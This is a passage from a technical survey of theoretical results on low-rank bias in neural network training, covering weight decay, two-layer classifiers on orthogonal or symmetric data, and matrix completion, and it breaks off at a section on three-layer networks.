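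With the penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, each step of SGD also multiplies the old weights by $1-2\eta\lambda$. Going back $n$ steps from step $T$ gives

$$W_T=(1-2\eta\lambda)^n\,W_{T-n}+(\text{a matrix of rank at most }nb).$$

The first term shrinks exponentially with $n$, so the current weights mostly consist of recent gradients. If the norm of the layer changes little from step to step late in training, the normalised matrix $W_T/\|W_T\|$ is eventually within $\epsilon$ of a matrix whose rank is at most

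$$\frac{b\,\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

For a convolutional layer, this bound is multiplied by the number of image patches to which the layer applies its filters. The theorem holds for any differentiable loss and any initialization, and does not assume that the trained network fits the data.

The bound predicts lower rank for smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay, but it usually exceeds the layer width and so doesn't restrict the rank. Galanti and colleagues obtained an informative bound by training a network of width 10,000 on CIFAR-10 with $b=6$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.008$, which gives a bound of about 7,100 for $\epsilon=0.3$. With the more typical values $b=128$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, the bound for the same $\epsilon$ is about 2.4 million, far more than the width of any ordinary layer.

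Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG-16, a small vision transformer and fully connected networks, and counted the singular values above a small fraction of the largest, usually a thousandth. As predicted, the average count fell with smaller batches, larger step sizes or stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on the count.

The effect of batch size may have a simpler cause. One series of runs used $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.006$, so weight decay takes about 83,000 steps to shrink the initial weights by a factor of $e$. One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 6,250 steps with batches of 8, but only 391 with batches of 128. By epoch 60, when the schedule first lowered the step size, weight decay would have reduced the initial weights to about 1% of their size with batches of 8 and to 75% with batches of 128. Random initial weights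 have full rank, so networks trained with larger batches may have higher rank partly because they took fewer steps.

Lower rank tended to accompany slightly better test accuracy. The published version, *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), describes the effect as noticeable but marginal.

### Stationary points with weight decay

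Weight decay also restricts the points at which training can stop. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, analysed classification with the logistic loss and the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$. If the penalised loss has a Lipschitz gradient and the steps are small enough, its gradient tends to zero under gradient descent. Every limit point therefore satisfies

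$$\lambda W_k=-\nabla_{W_k}\mathcal L$$

for each layer $k$. For a deep linear network with one output, the right side is an outer product of two vectors, so every layer has rank at most 1. The 2018 theorem for linear classifiers gives rank-one layers only in the limit of infinite weights. Here the rank is exactly 1 or 0 at finite weights, and the data need not be separable.

For homogeneous networks, the same equation forces all layers to have equal norm. Taking the inner product of both sides with $W_k$ and applying Euler's formula to layer $k$ gives

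$$\lambda\|W_k\|_F^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\ell'(q_i)|\,q_i ,$$

where $q_i$ is the margin of example $i$. The right side is the same for every layer. Let $B$ now denote this common Frobenius norm. For inputs of length at most 1, no margin can exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms, and $|\ell'|$ is at most 1, so this product is at least $\lambda B^2$. Following the last step of Timor and colleagues' proof, the average ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm is then at least $(\lambda B^2)^{1/L}/B$.

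The right side of the equation above is also at most $1/e$, so $B$ is at most $1/\sqrt{e\lambda}$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^L\frac{\|W_k\|_2}{\|W_k\|_F}\;\ge\;\sqrt{e\lambda}\;e^{-1/L},$$

which is somewhat stronger than the bound stated in the paper. It applies at any nonzero stationary point, whereas Timor and colleagues need a global optimum.

The resulting bound is much weaker, about 0.012 for $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and three layers. In a three-layer network with one output, the average ratio is at least 1/3 for any weights, because the last layer is a row vector, whose ratio is always 1. The theorem therefore does not explain low rank in nonlinear networks at ordinary strengths of weight decay.

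The experiments provide better evidence. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained networks with two hidden layers of width 10 on 1,000 random inputs, with labels from a rapidly oscillating function. The average ratio rose with $\lambda$ even when the network misclassified many examples, so low rank in these runs did not depend on fitting the data.

They also measured six pretrained transformers, from BERT (110 million parameters) to GPT-J (6 billion). The norm ratios $\|W\|_F/\|W\|_2$ were far below the dimensions of the matrices. The paper calls this ratio the stable rank, but the usual stable rank is its square, so a ratio of 10 means a stable rank of 100. They did not measure matching models trained without weight decay, so the results cannot show that weight decay caused the low ratios.

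### Adding the weights of two networks

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori applied these ideas to model merging, which combines separately trained networks into one. They trained two networks on tasks with orthogonal inputs and added their weight matrices. After enough training, the sum performed nearly as well on each task as the network trained on that task. It did much worse when weight decay was too weak, or when the networks had learned conflicting labels for similar inputs.

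For a two-layer ReLU network with fixed outgoing weights, the reason is simple. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of $W$, while weight decay shrinks the initial weights. If an input $x'$ from the other task has an inner product of at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value with every training input, then after $t$ steps

$$\|W_tx'\|\;\le\;(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\|W_0x'\|+\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}.$$

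The experiments on synthetic data use $\eta=1$, $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and $t=10^5$, so the first term falls to about 0.005% of its initial size. The second term is small only if $\varepsilon$ is well below $10^{-4}$, so the tasks must be almost exactly orthogonal.

The paper attributes successful merging to low rank, and the norm ratios fell to small values in these runs. But the inequality requires only that the rows of $W$ lie close to the span of the training inputs, which can have many dimensions. In two-layer networks, then, merging works because weight decay removes the initial weights, whether or not the trained matrix has low rank.

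The table compares the conditions of the main theorems.

| Result | Network | Loss and data | Start and training | What has low rank | Does training reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor and colleagues, regression | deep ReLU, one output | exact fit, non-negative labels | none, since it concerns the minimum-norm solution | layers on average | no proof |
| Timor and colleagues, classification | same | margin 1 on every example | same | layers on average, with stable rank near 2 | no proof beyond KKT points |
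| Le and Jegelka | ReLU layers followed by linear ones, one output | logistic loss, separable data | gradient flow from a low loss, no zero entries in the limit direction | final linear layers, in the limit | yes, under these conditions |
| Wang and Jacot | linear, depth at least 3 | square loss on observed entries, weight decay | any start, SGD on single entries with small steps | all layers and their product | with probability 1, but possibly after an enormous time and without fitting the data |
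| Galanti and colleagues | most standard layers | any differentiable loss, weight decay | any start, mini-batch SGD, layer norm settles | each layer, approximately | yes, though the bound often exceeds the width |
| Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, linear | linear, one output | logistic loss, weight decay | gradient descent with small steps, Lipschitz gradient | each layer, exactly | yes, at every limit point |
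| Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, nonlinear | homogeneous, one output | same | any nonzero stationary point | layers on average, with a weak bound | assumed for ReLU |

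## Two-layer classifiers proved to reach low rank (2021–2023)

For nonlinear classifiers, the margin theorem shows only that gradient flow tends to a KKT point, and some KKT points have high rank. A proof of low rank must show either that training leads to a particular low-rank KKT point or that every KKT point has low rank for the given data. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers did both for two-layer networks, under strong assumptions about the data.

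### Infinitely wide networks

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, ruled out poor KKT points by letting the width go to infinity. The variation norm of a function is the smallest squared parameter norm of any two-layer network, of finite or infinite width, that computes it. If the initial neurons cover every direction, the loss is exponentially tailed, and gradient flow converges in direction, then the limit has the largest margin among all functions of the same variation norm, so it is a global optimum.

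The width matters because a neuron grows at a relative rate proportional to how much its direction improves the margin. If some unused direction were better than those in use, the neurons already pointing there would eventually overtake the others. A narrow network may have no neuron pointing there.

Chizat and Bach assumed convergence and gave no bound on the training time. Their main theorem also requires a differentiable activation, which allows the squared ReLU but excludes the ReLU itself. In experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons and two-dimensional inputs, the decision boundaries consisted of a few straight pieces, as one would expect from a norm that favours few neurons. However, the variation norm, like the parameter norm, does not directly favour parallel neurons, so the theorem gives no bound on rank.

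### Orthogonally separable data

Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, obtained low rank for networks of finite width. They call data orthogonally separable if $x_i^\top x_j>0$ for any two examples with the same label and $x_i^\top x_j\le0$ for any two with different labels. Any single example, multiplied by its label, is then a weight vector that separates the classes, except that examples from the other class may lie on the boundary. They trained both layers of a ReLU network by gradient flow on the logistic loss, from a small balanced initialisation.

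While the weights are tiny, each neuron either becomes inactive on every example or turns until it is active on all the examples of one class and none of the other. Its activation pattern then stays fixed, so the network becomes two separate linear networks, one trained on the positive examples and one on the negative. The rank-one theorem for linear classifiers applies to each. In the limit, every growing neuron points along $w_+$ or $w_-$, the shortest vectors that satisfy $w^\top x_i\ge1$ on the positive and negative examples respectively. The normalised first layer therefore tends to a matrix of rank at most 2.

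The proof also assumes that the support vectors of each class span the input space. Phuong and Lampert state a success probability of $1-2^{-m}$ for $m$ neurons, but this guarantees only that some neuron grows. To fit both classes, the network needs a growing neuron for each. If the output signs are random, each neuron grows to fit a given class with probability at least ¼, so both classes have such a neuron with probability at least $1-2(\tfrac34)^m$. This bound is 89% for 10 neurons and practically 100% for 100.

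In their experiment, they trained 100 neurons with stochastic gradient descent on 500 examples in 20 dimensions, and all but two singular values of the first layer ended near zero. A later paper, *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that training on such data also leads to neural collapse. Unlike most earlier theory, its proof does not treat the features as free variables.

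### Symmetric data

In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) assumed linearly separable, symmetric data, where each example $x$ comes with $-x$, which has the opposite label. They used the leaky ReLU $\phi(z)=\max(z,\gamma z)$ with $0<\gamma<1$. On such data, every global optimum of the margin problem is a network that computes a linear function and has a first layer of rank 1.

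A short proof starts from an identity that *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively* (2024) also uses:

$$\phi(z)=\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\,z+\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\,|z| .$$

By this identity, the network is the sum of a linear function $\beta^\top x$ and an even function $e(x)$. If $x$ has label $+1$, the margins of $x$ and $-x$ are $\beta^\top x+e(x)$ and $\beta^\top x-e(x)$, so the smaller one is at most $\beta^\top x$. The even part can therefore never increase the smallest margin. The linear part satisfies

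$$\|\beta\|=\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\Big\|\sum_jv_jw_j\Big\|\;\le\;\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j\|\;\le\;\tfrac{1+\gamma}{4}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The margin is as large as possible only if both inequalities are equalities and $\beta$ points along the maximum-margin separator $\hat w$. Every nonzero neuron then lies along $\hat w$ or $-\hat w$. Two opposite neurons with opposite output signs attain the bound, because their even parts cancel.

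Some KKT points on symmetric data are nonlinear and have smaller margins, so Lyu and colleagues had to follow the whole training path. Near zero, the symmetry gives every neuron the same linear dynamics. With $\mu=\tfrac1n\sum_iy_ix_i$, they are

$$\dot w_j\approx v_j\,\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\mu,\qquad \dot v_j\approx\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\mu^\top w_j ,$$

up to a constant factor in time. These equations turn each neuron towards $\mu$ or $-\mu$. The wide network then behaves like a network of two neurons, which converges to the optimum above. For $m$ neurons and a small enough Gaussian start, this happens with probability at least $1-2^{-(m-1)}$, or 99.8% for ten neurons. The theorem lets training time go to infinity at a fixed small scale, so it describes the end of actual runs and not only a double limit.

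Symmetry in the data is essential. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for any linearly separable data set, adding three suitable positive examples makes gradient flow from a small balanced start converge to a single leaky ReLU neuron with a suboptimal margin. One added example lies far out along $\hat w$ and pulls the neurons in that direction. The other two point in almost opposite directions, so separate neurons could classify them with smaller weights, as in Vardi and colleagues' example of a poor KKT point. The solution's low rank therefore prevents a larger margin.

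### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, found a condition under which only one KKT point exists. Their network is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^mv_j\,\phi(w_j^\top x),\qquad v_j=\pm\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\phi$ is again the leaky ReLU. The outgoing weights $v_j$ stay fixed, both signs occur, and training changes only $W$. Let $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ be the lengths of the shortest and longest of the $n$ inputs. The inputs count as nearly orthogonal if

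$$R_{\min}^2\;\ge\;\frac{3}{\gamma^3}\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{R_{\min}}\right)^2 n\,\max_{i\ne j}|x_i^\top x_j| .$$

The labels can be arbitrary. Under this condition, every KKT point of the max-margin problem for $W$ has the following properties:

- Every training example has margin exactly 1.
- All neurons with positive outgoing weights have the same incoming weights $w_+$, and all those with negative outgoing weights have the same $w_-$, so $W$ has rank at most 2.
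- $W$ is the global optimum, and no other KKT point exists.
- The decision boundary is linear, with $f(x)$ having the same sign as $z^\top x$ for a fixed vector $z$.
- With $m_+$ positive and $m_-$ negative neurons, the normalised margin of $z$ is at least $(\kappa+\gamma)/2$ times the best possible for a linear classifier, where $\kappa^2$ is the smaller of $m_+$ and $m_-$ divided by the larger.

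For equal numbers of positive and negative neurons and $\gamma=0.5$, the last guarantee is 75% of the best linear margin.

Frei and colleagues also proved that gradient flow from any starting weights, on the logistic or exponential loss, reaches the low loss that the margin theorem requires. A leaky ReLU never has slope zero, so every example always influences every neuron. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, moving every $w_j$ along $v_j\sum_iy_ix_i$ raises all the margins at once. Together with the margin theorem, this proves convergence to the rank-2 solution without assuming small initial weights.

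For fixed $\gamma$, Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions satisfy the condition with high probability once $d$ exceeds a constant times $n^2\log n$. The constant is large. With 100 standard Gaussian inputs and $\gamma=0.5$, the largest inner product between two normalised inputs must be below about 0.0004, which requires nearly 90 million dimensions.

### Why the neurons coincide

The rank bound follows from the KKT equations. To keep the formulas short, let all inputs have length 1, and let $p$ be the largest $|x_i^\top x_j|$ for $i\ne j$. The condition then reads $np\le\gamma^3/3$. At a KKT point,

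$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_iy_i\phi'_{ij}x_i ,$$

where $\phi'_{ij}$ is the slope of neuron $j$ on example $i$, a number between $\gamma$ and 1. Different neurons can have different slopes on the same example, and this is the only way in which neurons with the same sign can differ.

Define $s_i=\tfrac{\lambda_i}{m}\sum_j\phi'_{ij}$, which lies between $\gamma\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i$. Substituting the formula for $w_j$ into the network shows that example $i$ contributes between $\gamma s_i$ and $s_i$ to its own margin, and that the other examples together change this margin by at most $np\,s_{\max}$.

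Take the example with the largest $s_i$. Its multiplier is positive, so its margin is exactly 1, and

$$1\ge(\gamma-np)\,s_{\max}\ge\tfrac{2\gamma}{3}\,s_{\max}.$$

So $s_{\max}\le3/(2\gamma)$, and every $\lambda_i$ is at most $3/(2\gamma^2)$. Conversely, every example needs a margin of at least 1, so

$$1\le s_i+np\,s_{\max}\le s_i+\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2},$$

which gives $\lambda_i\ge s_i>\tfrac12$. No multiplier is zero, so all margins equal 1.

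With these bounds, the sign of $w_j^\top x_i$ is certain. For a neuron with a positive outgoing weight,

$$\sqrt m\,y_i\,w_j^\top x_i\;\ge\;\gamma\lambda_i-p\sum_{k\ne i}\lambda_k\;>\;\frac\gamma2-np\,\frac{3}{2\gamma^2}\;\ge\;0 .$$

Every such neuron therefore has slope 1 on all the positive examples and slope $\gamma$ on all the negative ones. Hence they all equal

$$w_+=\frac1{\sqrt m}\Big(\sum_{y_i=+1}\lambda_ix_i-\gamma\sum_{y_i=-1}\lambda_ix_i\Big).$$

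Exchanging the two classes gives $w_-$. Once the slopes are known, finding $w_+$ and $w_-$ is a strictly convex problem with a single solution, so there is only one KKT point. The global optimum also satisfies the KKT conditions, so it is that point.

If both labels occur, $w_+$ and $w_-$ are linearly independent and the rank is exactly 2. The leak $\gamma$ determines how close $W$ is to rank 1. For exactly orthogonal inputs of equal length, with equally many examples and neurons of each sign, the stable rank is $2(1+\gamma^2)/(1+\gamma)^2$, which is 1.11 for $\gamma=0.5$ and 1.67 for $\gamma=0.1$.

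### One step from a small start

The rank-2 theorem describes a limit direction, which training may approach very slowly if the initial weights are large. Frei and colleagues therefore proved a separate result for gradient descent with finite steps. It covers the logistic loss and smoothed versions of the leaky ReLU, such as

$$\phi(z)=\gamma z+(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1+e^z}{2} .$$

The inputs must again be nearly orthogonal, with a stricter constant, and the initial Gaussian weights must be very small compared with the step size. At the start, the stable rank of $W$ is of the order of its smaller dimension. With high probability, after one step it is below a constant that does not depend on $n$, $d$ or the width, and it stays below that constant for the rest of training.

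The first update shows why. While the weights are tiny, every output is close to zero, so each example has the same influence on the loss. Because the activation is smooth, its slope is also nearly the same for every neuron and example. With step size $\eta$, the weights become

$$W(1)\approx W(0)+\frac{\eta\,\phi'(0)}{2n}\;v\Big(\sum_iy_ix_i\Big)^{\!\top},$$

where $v$ is the vector of outgoing weights. The added matrix has rank 1, and it dominates $W(0)$ if the start is small enough. Afterwards, near-orthogonality keeps the examples' influences within a constant factor of each other. This lets Frei and colleagues bound the Frobenius norm from above and the spectral norm from below by multiples of the same growing sum.

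The constant in the proof is too large to be useful at ordinary widths. For inputs of equal length it is 51,200 when $\gamma=0.5$, and it is at least 5,120 for every $\gamma$, but the stable rank of a layer with 512 neurons cannot exceed 512. The theorem shows how the stable rank scales, but the first-step calculation and the experiments give a better idea of its size.

In one set of experiments, a network with 512 neurons learned to separate two Gaussian clusters from 100 examples in up to 10,000 dimensions, far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. Smaller initial weights and higher dimensions both reduced the stable rank further. With a large step size, most of the reduction came in the first step, which is consistent with the formula. Longer training continued to lower the stable rank when the step size was small.

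### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Frei and colleagues also tested a network that their theory doesn't cover on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The network had 512 ReLU neurons with biases, and they trained both layers for a million steps of stochastic gradient descent, using a batch size of 128 and a step size of 0.01. They compared TensorFlow's default initialisation with one whose first-layer weights were 50 times smaller, and averaged over five runs of each.

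With the default initialisation, the stable rank of the first layer never fell below 74. With a smaller initialisation, it dropped quickly to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. A random matrix of this shape has a stable rank of about 260, so training lowered it in both cases.

Accuracy on training and test images was almost the same for both initialisations, so low stable rank was not needed for good predictions on this task and did not noticeably improve them. The default initialisation probably hid much of the low-rank structure, since a large random matrix plus a low-rank update still has a high stable rank. The data may also have lowered the stable rank. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so all the images share a large average component, which can produce one dominant singular value whatever the classes are.

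### Gradient descent with leaky ReLU and ReLU

Smoothing the activation made finite steps easier to analyse. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, analysed them without this smoothing. They fixed the outgoing weights and assumed nearly orthogonal inputs, the logistic loss and a small Gaussian initialisation. They then tracked how much each input contributes to each neuron's weights.

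For leaky ReLU, Kou and colleagues proved that the stable rank of the positive neurons' weights and that of the negative neurons' weights each tend to 1 at a rate of order $1/\log t$. This is consistent with the rank-2 theorem, since each group can tend to its own direction. The loss falls like $1/t$, whereas Frei and colleagues proved a bound of order $1/\sqrt t$ for the smoothed activation. All the normalised margins become equal, but Kou and colleagues had to assume convergence in direction to conclude that the limit is a KKT point.

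For ReLU, they proved only that the stable rank of each group eventually stays below a constant. On exactly orthogonal inputs, it tends to about 2. At the start, each positive neuron is active on a random half of the positive examples. Because the inputs are orthogonal, training cannot activate it on the other half, so its weights grow only along the inputs in its own half. After long training, the weights of the group are approximately proportional to $BX_+$, where the rows of $X_+$ are the positive inputs and $B$ is a random matrix of zeros and ones. With $m$ positive neurons and $k$ positive examples of unit length, the squared Frobenius norm of $BX_+$ is about $mk/2$ and its squared spectral norm is about $mk/4$, so their ratio, the stable rank, is about 2.

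The ordinary rank is much higher than the stable rank. With 512 positive neurons and 100 positive examples, $B$ almost certainly has rank 100. Its largest singular value is about 114, and the other 99 lie roughly between 6 and 16. So a constant can bound the stable rank even when the ordinary rank is as high as the data allow.

Phuong and Lampert's ReLU networks reach rank 2 because any two examples of the same class have a strictly positive inner product. Training a neuron on one example therefore helps activate it on the rest of that class. This never happens with orthogonal inputs, and a similar separation produced several directions in the regression results of Town and colleagues.

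The table compares the conditions. Low rank always refers to the first layer.

| Result | Activation and trained layers | Loss and data | Start and training | Rank | Does training reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chizat and Bach | smooth, such as squared ReLU; both layers, infinite width | exponentially tailed; distinct inputs | neurons in every direction; gradient flow | no claim | convergence assumed |
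| Phuong and Lampert | ReLU; both | logistic; orthogonally separable, support vectors of each class span the space | small, balanced; gradient flow | at most 2 in the limit direction | yes, with high probability |
| Lyu and colleagues | leaky ReLU; both | logistic; separable and symmetric | small Gaussian; gradient flow | 1 in the limit direction | yes, with high probability |
| Frei and colleagues, limit | leaky ReLU; first | logistic or exponential; nearly orthogonal | any; gradient flow | at most 2 in the limit direction | yes |
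| Frei and colleagues, finite time | smoothed leaky ReLU; first | logistic; nearly orthogonal | very small Gaussian; gradient descent | stable rank below a constant from the first step | yes, with high probability |
| Kou and colleagues, leaky | leaky ReLU; first | logistic; nearly orthogonal | small Gaussian; gradient descent | stable rank of each sign group tends to 1 | yes, with high probability |
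| Kou and colleagues, ReLU | ReLU; first, width at least of order $\log n$ | same | same | stable rank of each sign group below a constant | yes, with high probability |

### Smooth activations

In 2026, *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* extended the idea of a low-rank first update to networks with several outputs. It considers a two-layer network with $K$ outputs, square loss and whitened inputs, and trains only the first layer by gradient descent. The initial weight matrix is $\varepsilon$ times a matrix with orthonormal columns. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a smooth activation has almost the same slope at every input it receives, so the first gradient is close to a matrix of rank at most $K$. A ReLU's slope depends on the sign of its input, however small the weights are. This helps explain why, in the paper's experiments, training stayed closer to a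 low-dimensional subspace with smooth activations than with ReLU.

The paper identifies a fixed $2K$-dimensional subspace that depends only on the initial weights and the first gradient, and bounds how much each step can change the weights outside the corresponding block. The bound is small when the gradient's leading singular directions barely turn and its remaining singular values are small. The paper supports these conditions with experiments but does not prove them. With one output, the subspace has dimension 2, the same number as in the theorem of Frei and colleagues.

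This theorem concerns the change in the weights, so the layer itself comes close to rank $2K$ only if $\varepsilon$ and the total change outside the block are both small. In further experiments, networks restricted to such subspaces from the start classified Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images nearly as well as full networks.

### What a linear boundary costs

A linear decision boundary is ideal if the classes are two Gaussian clusters with opposite means. Frei and colleagues trained a network on such data with 15% of the labels flipped. The network fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and still reached 85% test accuracy, the best possible with that much label noise.

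The same bias prevents the network from generalising on XOR data. Here the inputs form four noisy clusters around $\mu_1$, $-\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular and equally long. The first two clusters have label $+1$ and the other two $-1$. In high enough dimension the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so gradient flow fits them perfectly but ends with a linear boundary, and every linear classifier has a test error of 50% on this data. Neither greater width nor a different initialisation changes this. Stopping early might help, since Frei and colleagues cite work in which early-stopped ReLU networks learn noisy XOR data even in high dimension.

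A linear boundary also makes the classifier sensitive to small input changes. With $n$ orthogonal inputs of length 1 and equally many neurons of each sign, the limit in the theorem of Frei and colleagues has $z$ proportional to $\sum_iy_ix_i$. The distance from any training input to the boundary is then

$$\frac{|z^\top x_i|}{\|z\|}=\frac1{\sqrt n},$$

and no linear classifier can do better for all inputs at once. For 100 examples, moving an input by a tenth of its length is enough to change its class. Inputs with different labels are $\sqrt2$ apart, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would tolerate changes of up to 0.71. One fixed direction, $z$, works against every example, which makes the harmful change easy to find.

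Classifiers with nonlinear boundaries can have the same problem. Frei and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir that ReLU networks trained on similar data also tend towards solutions that small changes to the input can fool. By contrast, Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust classifiers for clustered data when the network uses polynomial ReLU activations instead of the usual ones.

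Even when the limit is robust, training can first make a network less robust. In the two-neuron network that Smorodinsky and colleagues studied, standard initialisation with zero biases puts the decision boundary exactly midway between the two training points. Training from unequal initial weights then moves the boundary off centre, and it returns only at the logarithmic rate described earlier.

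## Which observed entries allow a low-rank completion (from 2024)

The recovery theorems for matrix sensing assume restricted isometry, which matrix completion never satisfies, even in problems that training solves easily. For example, if only the first column of a 2 × 2 matrix is observed, a two-layer network started near zero still ends close to rank 1. Matrix completion therefore needed a separate condition, based on the positions of the observed entries.

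### The graph of observed entries

Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, describe the observed positions with a bipartite graph that has a node for each row and each column. An edge joins row $i$ to column $j$ if entry $(i,j)$ is observed. The observations are connected if the graph is in one piece after removing rows and columns with no observed entries.

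For rank-1 matrices it is easy to see why this matters. If $w_{ij}=u_iv_j$ with no zeros, then $w_{il}=w_{ij}w_{kl}/w_{kj}$, so three edges that lead from row $i$ to column $l$ determine the entry $w_{il}$. Longer paths work the same way. A connected graph that reaches every row and column therefore allows only one rank-1 completion. If the graph has two pieces, one can multiply the $u_i$ in one piece by any number and divide its $v_j$ by the same number without changing an observed entry. A 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and nothing else observed has the rank-1 completions

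$$\begin{pmatrix}1&a\\1/a&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a\neq0.$$

Rank-1 solutions are thus plentiful when the graph is disconnected, but training may not find one.

Bai and colleagues trained two-layer networks from small random weights on three problems, each with one more observed entry than the last:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&?\\3&?&?\\?&?&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&2&?\\3&4&?\\?&?&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&2&?\\3&4&?\\6&?&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

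The first two problems are disconnected, because the 5 shares no row or column with another observed entry. On the first, the network found neither the lowest rank nor the smallest nuclear norm. On the second, it found the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. In the third problem, the 6 connects the observed entries, and the network reached rank 2, the lowest possible, without minimising the nuclear norm. Across all observation patterns of a 3 × 3 matrix, the network found the lowest rank if and only if the pattern was connected.

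### Two independent systems at depth 2

The diagonal 2 × 2 problem shows what goes wrong. Write $W=W_2W_1$, let $a_i$ be row $i$ of $W_2$ and $b_j$ column $j$ of $W_1$, so that $w_{ij}=a_i^\top b_j$. With both diagonal entries equal to 1, gradient flow on the square loss is

$$\dot a_i=(1-a_i^\top b_i)\,b_i,\qquad \dot b_i=(1-a_i^\top b_i)\,a_i,\qquad i=1,2.$$

The pair $(a_1,b_1)$ never influences $(a_2,b_2)$. Within each pair, the sum $a_i+b_i$ grows without turning while the difference $a_i-b_i$ shrinks. From a vanishing start, $a_i$ and $b_i$ therefore both tend to the unit vector $q_i$ along $a_i(0)+b_i(0)$, and the network ends at

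$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=q_1^\top q_2 .$$

The matrix has singular values $1+|c|$ and $1-|c|$, for example 1.5 and 0.5 when $q_1$ and $q_2$ are 60° apart. Random initial weights, however small, give rank 2 with probability 1, because nothing turns the two directions towards each other.

All these endpoints have nuclear norm 2, the smallest possible. Bai and colleagues proved that the nuclear norm is always minimal when each piece of a disconnected graph is complete, meaning that the data include every entry where its rows and columns meet. They assume that the limit as the initialisation shrinks to zero exists and fits the data.

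The result follows from the conservation law between layers. This law holds separately for each piece, so the factors of each piece are balanced in the limit. Balanced factors have the smallest squared norm of any factors with the same product, and at depth 2 this is twice the product's nuclear norm. Summing over the blocks $M_c$ therefore gives $\|W\|_*\le\sum_c\|M_c\|_*$. No completion can have a nuclear norm below this sum, because replacing the entries outside the blocks with zeros never increases the norm. In the second 3 × 3 problem above, the minimum is $\sqrt{34}+5\approx10.83$.

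When the data are disconnected, training also no longer follows greedy low-rank learning. In one experiment, the corners of a 3 × 3 matrix were 1, 3, 3 and 9, the centre was 5, and the other four entries were unknown. The corner block has singular value 10, compared with 5 for the centre, so the network learned the corners first, then learned the centre separately and finished at rank 2. The greedy algorithm also ends at rank 2 here, but it always fills the unknown entries with zeros, whereas the network's values varied from run to run. Li, Luo and Lyu had assumed that each phase ends at a point where no nearby matrix of the same rank fits better. That assumption fails here because the first phase ends at a saddle even among rank-1 matrices, one of which could fit both the corners and the centre.

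### What is proved for connected data

For two-layer networks, Bai and colleagues proved that when training leaves a saddle of rank $k$, it enters the set of weights with rank $k+1$ under two conditions. The saddle must meet the second-order conditions for a minimum among weights with the same hidden directions, and the matrix of errors on the observed entries must have a unique largest singular value. They also proved that the final matrix has the lowest possible rank if training reaches an optimum at every rank along the way and if the limit as the initial weights shrink to zero exists and fits the data.

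In the experiments, connectivity went together with reaching the optimum at each rank, but this second theorem does not assume it. In one 4 × 4 problem with a single missing entry, the matrix has rank 3 only if that entry is 1.2. As the initial weights shrank, the fourth singular value of the learned matrix kept falling. Bai and colleagues left a proof that starts from connectivity to future work.

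Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, gave a bound for the smallest connected case, a 2 × 2 matrix with an observed first column. Both rows of $W_2$ now interact with the same vector $b_1$. If the flow reaches zero loss, the squared sine of the angle between $a_i$ and the line through $b_1$ is at most

$$\frac{\|W_2(0)\|_F^2}{2w_{i1}^2}\left(\sqrt{\|b_1(0)\|^4+4w_{11}^2+4w_{21}^2}+\|b_1(0)\|^2\right).$$

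For two observed ones, a negligible $b_1(0)$ and $\|W_2(0)\|_F=0.1$, both angles are below 7°. The second column contains no data, so $b_2$ never changes. The network's prediction for that column therefore depends on its initial weights, and low rank does not imply recovery in this case.

### What a third layer changes

With three layers, an entry of the end-to-end matrix is

$$w_{ij}=\sum_{k,l}(W_3)_{ik}(W_2)_{kl}(W_1)_{lj},$$

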